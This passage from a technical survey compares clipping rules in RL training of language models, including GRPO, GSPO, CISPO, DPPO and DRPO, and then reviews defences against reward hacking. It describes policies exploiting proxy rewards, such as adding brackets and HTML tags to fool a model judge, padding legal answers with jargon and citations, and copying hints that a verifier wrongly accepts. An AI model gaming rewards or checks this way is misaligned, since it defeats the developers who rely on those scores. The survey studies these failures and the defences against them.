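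A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 bases each token's advantage mainly on about the next 20 tokens. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.998, which extends this to about 500. The final score still has almost no direct effect on the opening tokens, so the method depends on an accurate critic. The AIME 2024 scores confirm this:

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
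| DAPO (no critic) | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO with a fixed $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

VAPO scored 60% or 61% in all three of its runs, so its score was not luck. But the critic does not account for all of its ten-point lead over DAPO. Without the extra imitation of correct answers, which does not require a critic, the lead shrinks to four points, or about one question on a 30-question exam. No run replaced the critic with a group average and kept everything else the same. VAPO also matched DAPO's score in 60% as many steps, but the step count does not include the compute used to train the critic.

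### Standard practice in 2026

Despite these results, most published work on language models in 2026 uses no critic. Pan and colleagues call critic-free methods, particularly GRPO, the mainstream approach. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on language models and Go, describes GRPO as widely used. Research papers may not reflect what the largest companies do internally.

Researchers vary the details of GRPO but generally keep PPO's clipped objective. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) combines the clipped objective with a KL penalty and rewards of 0 or 1 from an automatic checker, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. GRPO therefore has the clip's weaknesses whenever training makes several updates per batch, and the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2 does not always suit it. DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement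 learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 because a low value can discard the gradients of many tokens.

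## 2025 to 2026: Redesigning the clip for language models

GRPO dropped PPO's critic but kept its clip. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step and gives most of them tiny probabilities. Starting in 2025, several groups training large models concluded that the clip was blocking the wrong updates and redesigned it.

### What one token's ratio measures

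Suppose a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.0001 under the old policy, and updates on the same batch have already raised it to 0.001. Its ratio is 10, above the usual upper limit of 1.2, so clipping removes its gradient, although only 0.0009 of probability has moved. Suppose also that a token in a wrong answer has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just above the usual lower limit of 0.8, so the next update can push it down further, although 0.19 of probability has already moved, over 200 times as much as for the first token.

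In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain this as a sampling problem. The total variation between two policies is half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy, but the clip checks $|\rho - 1|$ for only a single draw. If the rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, $|\rho - 1|$ is 9 for the rare token and 0.0009 for every other token. The average is 0.0018, which gives a total variation of 0.0009, but a draw of the rare token gives 9, far above that average.

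Such draws happen often in long answers. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping affected most often. They conclude that clipping interferes with reasoning, because the lists contain many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". But the lists also contain "the" and commas, and tokens that appear often tend to rank high in raw counts.

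Their other experiment is better evidence. They removed the clip only for tokens with an old probability below 0.1, and a small Qwen model learned considerably faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked best. When they removed only the upper limit, the gain was small, and when they removed only the lower limit, early learning sped up but entropy then collapsed and performance fell.

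### Two programs with different probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs hold the same parameters but do the arithmetic slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Ratios can then differ from 1 even before the first update on a batch, and the relative differences are largest for rare tokens.

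*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a case where this mismatch stopped the reward from rising. The correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only a little over 0.9. Most of the error came from the network's final layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward began to increase.

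Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". This creates a further problem, because a small change in the parameters can switch which experts handle a token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used for the same answer. GRPO trained this model properly only when the program recorded and reused the old policy's choice of experts.

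The mismatch also makes "the old policy" ambiguous. Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and clip relative to the recomputed values. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this allowed the mismatch to grow until training collapsed, while training stayed stable when the limits were relative to the generating program's probabilities. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

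### A higher upper limit

*DAPO* makes the simplest change, raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.8. In early runs with the ordinary clip, entropy fell quickly and the model's answers to a question became nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit mostly kept unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit because loosening it could push unlikely tokens' probabilities to zero.

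*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it. According to *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the upper limit has the stronger effect when the two limits are symmetric, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 makes a modest difference for any one token. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. If it rises by the maximum every time, it reaches 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. Exploits can also grow faster. When a whole answer is treated as one action, the exploit that needed 35 batches to grow from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 would need 26.

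The measured gain from the higher clip limit is also modest. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and together they raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. The higher limit raised it from 36% to 38%, a difference of less than one question. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing questions that the model always or never answered correctly. Each change's measured gain may have depended on the order in which the changes were added.

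### One ratio for the whole answer

Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba, argue that the ratio should cover the same unit as the reward, which is the whole answer. Their method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios in the clipped objective with

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. Averaging makes this number vary very little, so the limits are extremely tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. They still allow large changes in long answers. At the upper limit, an answer of 1,000 tokens has become 49% more probable, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times more probable.

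Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with a tuned version of GRPO on the mixture-of-experts model. At the same training compute, GSPO had higher training accuracy and better benchmark results, and it did not need to record which experts were chosen. GSPO also clipped a share of tokens about 100 times larger than GRPO did, because it removes the whole answer when the answer's ratio crosses a limit.

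*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) attributes its improvement to better importance weights. Each token's weight is based on a single sample at that position, which the paper says adds noise instead of correcting for the change in policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this explanation by removing GSPO's weights and keeping its clip. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably comes from which answers the clip excludes. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit and so cannot distinguish its parts.

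### Capped weights with every gradient kept

MiniMax blamed the clip for its model's failure to develop long reasoning. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark the point where a model reconsiders, but MiniMax's model rarely used them before training. After the first of 16 rounds of updates on a batch, the ratios for these words exceeded the limit, so the words contributed nothing to the remaining rounds. Raising the limit as in *DAPO* did not help enough.

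The company's alternative, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling), returns to REINFORCE and caps only the importance weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, c)\big)\,\hat A_i\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})\right].$$

The symbol sg means the program treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. With a cap of $c = 3$, a token whose ratio is 10 gets a weight of 3, whereas PPO's clip would remove its contribution to the gradient if its advantage were positive. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched *DAPO*'s accuracy in half as many training steps.

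CISPO does not limit how far a token's probability can move. To test the consequences, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. CISPO collapsed as the mismatch between the training and inference programs grew, and plain importance weighting without a cap collapsed later. Plain importance weighting became stable when they blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token in a wrong answer after that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates.

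### Limiting how much probability moves

Qi and colleagues therefore limit the divergence directly. Computing it over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then simply the change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO removes a token's gradient if

$$|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)| > \delta$$

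and the update would increase the change further. The experiments used a $\delta$ of 0.15 or 0.2. Tracking the 20 most probable tokens separately gave similar results.

Qi and colleagues also adapted TRPO's lower bound to undiscounted answers of at most $T$ tokens. If rewards are at most $\xi$ in absolute value, the surrogate overstates the improvement by no more than $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest total variation at any position. But the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi T D$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For answers of 1,000 tokens, that limit is about 0.001, or 150 times smaller than the $\delta$ of 0.15. As with TRPO, the evidence for DPPO therefore has to come from experiments. In five larger runs, mostly on mixture-of-experts models, it learned faster and more stably than both CISPO and GRPO with the raised limit.

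BandPO arrives at a similar rule from another direction. It keeps PPO's clip but calculates a separate interval for each token from a fixed divergence budget $\delta$. For total variation, a token with an old probability of $p$ gets the limits $1 \pm \delta/p$, which is exactly DPPO's condition. For the KL divergence, the limits on the new probability $q$ are the two solutions of

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \delta.$$

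With the recommended budget of 0.05, a token with probability 0.0001 can rise to about 0.049, and one with probability 0.99 can fall to about 0.92. DPPO's KL version uses the same formula and threshold, so the two methods block the same updates when their old probabilities are equal.

On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's, and 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than GRPO's with the raised limit. Part of this advantage depends on tuning, since on the 3-billion-parameter model BandPO with a budget of 0.03 or 0.10 did no better than GRPO with the raised limit. Solving the KL equation also takes more computation than an ordinary clip.

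Both methods cut off a token's gradient abruptly and do nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues' Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO) fixes this with the smooth penalty that Xie and colleagues had used for PPO, multiplied by the token's old probability:

$$\rho_t\,\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)\,(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

When an update would move a token's probability further from its value under the old policy, the penalty multiplies the token's gradient by $1 - |\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|/\delta$. This multiplier shrinks to zero at DPPO's boundary and is negative beyond it, which pushes the probability back toward its old value.

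The table compares the rules on the two tokens from the start of this section. The rare token belongs to a good answer and the common one to a bad answer. The GSPO row assumes that each answer has 1,000 tokens and that only the listed token's probability has changed.

| Method | Rare token, 0.0001 → 0.001 | Common token, 0.99 → 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | blocked above 0.00012 | allowed down to 0.79 |
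| DAPO | blocked above 0.000128 | allowed down to 0.79 |
| GSPO | blocked, with the whole answer | allowed |
| CISPO | allowed, with a capped weight | allowed |
| DPPO (total variation, $\delta = 0.15$) | allowed | blocked below 0.84 |
| BandPO (KL, $\delta = 0.05$) | allowed | blocked below 0.92 |
| DRPO ($\delta = 0.15$) | allowed, at 99% strength | reversed, at 27% strength |

GSPO gives the same results as PPO here because it also uses ratios, but it would not clip the rare token's rise in an answer of more than about 5,800 tokens. DPPO's result for the common token depends on the threshold, since a $\delta$ of 0.2 would allow the fall to 0.80.

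In six settings, some with 8-bit arithmetic that worsens the mismatch, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of every other method that Yao and colleagues tried. GRPO and Xie and colleagues' original penalty often collapsed at low precision. Training with no limit sometimes worked very well, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%. Yao and colleagues credit DRPO's success mainly to its pulling probabilities back once they cross the boundary. However, they give the threshold in these runs as 12.5. If that number is $\delta$, the multiplier never falls below 0.92, because no probability can change by more than 1, so the penalty never reverses an update.

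Nearly all of these experiments used rule-based rewards, but Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps the reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO, and after 450 steps it was 70.3 and 45.2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate at step 150 was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. Later DPPO checkpoints had higher rewards but lower win rates, which Qi and colleagues describe as reward hacking. DPPO's better limit on each update therefore made the learned reward rise faster but did not prevent over-optimisation. They chose step 150 for its AlpacaEval score, so the 80.9% is somewhat flattering.

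### Random rewards

A 2025 result made gains of this kind harder to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when trained on rewards assigned by coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer exam.

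A random reward does not depend on the answer, so without clipping its expected gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. *Spurious Rewards* attributed the improvement from random rewards to the clip. Because the upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, random rewards on balance reinforce whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a code-like style, which works well on these problems.

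Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards brought stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derived limits on the clipping bias and concluded that it is too small for the model to learn from. Clipping does lower entropy under random rewards, but lower entropy alone did not reliably improve accuracy. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain, although they too tested mainly on MATH-500. Another group they cite found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. The studies used different prompts,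 models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones, so a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a reward is informative. The result also calls for some caution about the redesigned clips, because most of their tests used Qwen models and mathematics problems. BandPO's gains on a Llama model and Qi and colleagues' additional tests on Llama are therefore useful.

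### Comparisons at equal compute

The most thorough comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters under many settings and fitted each run's accuracy on held-out problems with

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used and $R_0$ the starting accuracy. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $B$ measures how efficiently the run approaches it, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain.

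Starting from a simple GRPO-like recipe, Khatri and colleagues found much higher ceilings with GSPO and CISPO than with *DAPO*'s objective. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. They then combined CISPO with their other best choices and switched one choice at a time back to its original setting. Switching back to *DAPO*'s objective gave a similar ceiling but made training less efficient ($B$ was 1.77 instead of 2.01). The combined recipe also computes the final layer in 32-bit numbers, as MiniMax had done, to reduce the mismatch between the generation and training programs. This fix raised the simple recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by about 0.02. Much of *DAPO*'s earlier deficit may therefore have come from the mismatch.

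The ceilings are extrapolations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau typically appears only late in training, far beyond most groups' budgets. But Khatri and colleagues extended one run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and its accuracy closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half.

Training with CISPO stayed stable in that run but collapsed in Qi and colleagues' tests. Numerical precision probably explains much of the difference, because Qi and colleagues trained their small model in a 16-bit format to expose instability. If so, the choice of clip matters most when the mismatch is large.

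There is little evidence comparing the other methods at equal compute. Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO at equal training compute, but they were testing their own method. MiniMax's claim for CISPO is based on the number of training steps. DPPO, BandPO and DRPO are newer than Khatri and colleagues' study, and their designers compared accuracy over the course of training, not at matched GPU-hours. It is therefore unclear whether limiting divergence beats GSPO, or CISPO with the precision fix, at equal compute.

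### Objectives in open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have not settled on one objective. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (May 2026) describes training with CISPO, with the weight limited to between zero and an upper cap. MiniMax has kept an objective that does not limit how far a token's probability can move, and its earlier work on numerical precision may partly explain why this works. Yao and colleagues write that Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses online policy mirror descent, which controls policy changes with a penalty instead of a clip.

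## 2025 to 2026: Reward models and updates built to resist exploitation

When Qi and colleagues trained with DPPO for longer on a learned reward, rewards rose but win rates fell, so a better clip does not make a faulty reward safe to optimise. Other work from 2025 and 2026 changes the reward itself or how much each update relies on it.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the policy gradient depends on how much the scores differ among answers that the policy actually gives, which accuracy does not measure. If those scores are nearly equal, the gradient is close to zero, even if their order is perfect.

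Suppose a policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and nonsense almost never. One reward model scores nonsense 0, the plain answer 0.99 and the good answer 1, so it ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores the plain answer 0, nonsense 0.5 and the good answer 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrong. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, raising the good answer's probability to 50% takes about 100 times as many steps with the first model, because its scores for the plain and good answers differ by only 0.01, compared with 1 for the second model.

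*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the current policy. In the example it is 0.000009 for the accurate model and 0.09 for the inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues' main theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and to language models as well as simple policies. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small.

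Razin and colleagues also proved that, for policies with a separate parameter for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also showed that training such policies can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, if it scores one good answer far above the rest. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a model may clearly separate answers that one policy often gives and another never does. Best-of-n, however, uses only the reward model's ranking, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for it.

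GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove the slowdown in the example, but it also enlarges small differences that are only noise.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using the leave-one-out method, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward. They compared six proxies on the same scale. Five were trained on different mixtures of comparisons and ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The sixth was the true reward with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance to 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on this squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward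 itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow.

High variance can also speed up exploitation, because differences in reward caused by the reward model's errors count towards the variance. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most for every starting policy, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. With longer training in the main experiment, policies trained on learned proxies reached a plateau in true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward, and their true reward sometimes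 fell.

### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

If developers knew which scores were unreliable, they could discount them and still keep the large score differences that speed up learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, describes a 2023 proposal by Thomas Coste and colleagues to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. One version uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

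Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores one answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The second answer has the higher average, 1.1 against 1.0, but its lowest score is 0.1 against 0.9. Using the lowest score protects against an error that only one model makes. If all three models overrate long answers, the ensemble offers no protection. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues observed such shared errors and concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

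Ono and colleagues tested an ensemble of three reward models on policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They made each reward model smaller so that the ensemble's total size was comparable to that of a single model. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble did worse than ordinary Dr. GRPO for all four policies. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Dr. GRPO made both policies worse than before reinforcement learning, while the ensemble left them almost unchanged, with win rates of 38% and 47% against reference answers. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are harder to exploit, so splitting the same capacity across three models makes each one easier to exploit.

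Pan and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward model needs only one network. It predicts several quantiles of the score for each answer and uses their spread to set an interval, adjusted on held-out data so that it contains the true score 90% of the time. The width of the interval gives a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each answer. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores leaves an estimate of the real differences, $\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2$. The advantage becomes

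$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2 + \sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}.$$

In their earlier example, GRPO gave a padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and a good one −0.15. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good answer's also falls, to about −0.22. The formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the padded answer has inflated, so training continues to discourage the good answer.

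Pan and colleagues tested how well the model predicts scores in three existing datasets. On the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals, it explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing method. They trained no policies in these experiments, so they have no evidence from a held-out judge on whether the method prevents or delays exploitation, although they claim in their abstract that it reduces reward hacking. The calibration also relies on new answers resembling the held-out data, which becomes less plausible as training changes the policy.

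### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change where the policy goes. If a slight change to an answer sharply raises its score, while true quality changes gradually, the score is probably wrong. They therefore steer training away from steep regions by maximising

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ here sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the program computes the policy gradient twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones. In one setup this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

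The supporting proof covers Gaussian policies with continuous actions, for which "a slight change" has a clear meaning. It does not cover language models. It also addresses only errors that produce steep rewards. If the reward model consistently overrates a broad class of answers, regularisation may lead the policy towards those answers.

Ackermann and colleagues use the same idea to explain why resetting the reference policy helps. If training converges before each reset, every round multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, up to rescaling, which is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. But no single run with a weaker penalty matched the resets, so how training reaches the optimum must matter too. During each round the gradient first grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward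 model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Resets raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They then tested explicit regularisation without a KL penalty. The table gives the win rates of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaFarm and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the reward for correctness came from either a rule or a small language model acting as judge.

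| Training | AlpacaFarm (%) | GSM8K, rule (%) | GSM8K, model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 44.2 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

The judge on GSM8K was given the correct answer, but without regularisation the policy still obtained high scores by adding brackets and HTML tags. Accuracy on test problems does not depend on the judge, so the last column is good evidence that regularisation prevented this exploit within the length of the run. The AlpacaFarm result is weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the final answers. Ackermann and colleagues also stopped runs early according to win rate, so the test does not show what would happen with longer training. The gains over a KL penalty were under 2 points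 for the two smaller models.

The penalty shrinks the gradient that Razin and colleagues showed is necessary for fast learning, so too strong a penalty could stop useful learning. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for each model size.

### Discounting advantages that could change sign

Ono and colleagues argue that reward hacking often begins when a reward model gets the sign of an answer's advantage wrong, so that training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. Their method, SignCert-PO, computes the smallest change to the reward model that would reverse the sign for each answer.

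A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numerical features $h$ and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If only these final weights may change, the smallest change that brings answer $j$'s advantage to zero is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed size of the error in the weights. This amounts to subtracting $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$ from the advantage's magnitude, so an answer unlike the rest of its group needs a larger lead.

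Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5 and lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The first answer's advantage falls to $0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.3$. The second's falls to $0.5 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.5$, so training makes that answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. The program sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the advantages in each batch changes sign. That share was 40% in one set of experiments.

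The next table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's answer to the reference answer, in percent. The "best rival" column gives the highest score among the ensemble and two other methods for resisting reward hacking.

| Policy and task | Before | Dr. GRPO | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
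| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, though by small margins for the 3-billion-parameter policies. The gold judge scored no answers during policy training, but it had labelled the reward model's training data, and Ono and colleagues used its win rates to choose every method's settings. SignCert-PO's advantage might be smaller under a fully held-out judge.

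On summaries with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's final gold reward was higher than the best level that Dr. GRPO reached at any point, so stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have matched it. But both methods collapsed when Ono and colleagues cut the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001. SignCert-PO therefore widens the range of settings in which training works but does not prevent exploitation by itself.

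### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Some recent failures under GRPO came from rewards simple enough to inspect. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a hand-written reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 did not prevent this.

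The answers may be missing because the responses were cut off, not because the policy learned to avoid answering. The instructions put the answer on the last line, and the program cut off every response at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit, and by the end of training the responses filled all the available space. The trained policy got 66% of the roughly 35 questions it answered right, compared with 56% before training, but 35 questions are too few to show that its legal reasoning survived. The experiment also used only one seed.

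Citations became about ten times as common. In a smaller sample, all 12 case names the researchers extracted passed an automatic format check, and one, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk suggest, but did not test, counting only citations found in a legal database, asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length.

### Adding several rewards together

Rewarding correctness does not necessarily stop a policy from exploiting an easier reward added alongside it. In the three-action model described earlier, Li and colleagues proved that expected GRPO updates converge to the action that favours the easier reward, whatever the starting policy. The proof covers any combination of the two rewards that treats them alike, gives credit for earning just one, and gives at least as much for earning both.

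Giving the easier reward a small weight is an unreliable defence because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If none of four answers to a hard question is correct and only one is short, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, which produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. In one experiment, a faulty checker rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters kept nearly all of its accuracy, but one with 1.7 billion gave negative answers almost every time.

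Li and colleagues propose making the second reward conditional on the first. In their tests, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. They measured how often at least one of four attempts at a held-out problem was correct:

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | At least one correct (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 |
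| Sum of correctness and brevity | 22.0 | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if correct | 58.1 | 175 |

The conditional reward also prevented the collapse in programming tasks and in a 30-billion-parameter model. It removes the incentive for short wrong answers rather than just delaying the exploit, but it gives no protection if the correctness check is faulty. Developers also have to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues trained on each reward alone for 300 steps and chose the one that changed the policy least. This was correctness every time, but they warn that a small change does not guarantee a sound reward.

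Image generators are also often trained on several learned rewards, such as scores for visual appeal and for matching the prompt. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider visual reward models more prone to hacking than those for text, with generators earning higher scores for worse-looking pictures. Many image generators turn noise into a picture through deterministic steps. Flow-GRPO adds randomness to these steps to produce different attempts that GRPO can compare. One extension, Multi-GRPO, normalises the advantage for each reward separately, then takes a weighted sum. In Li and colleagues' text experiments, a similar method collapsed onto the easier reward, which is a reason to check image generators for the same failure.

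### A verifier that accepts wrong answers

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which a language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

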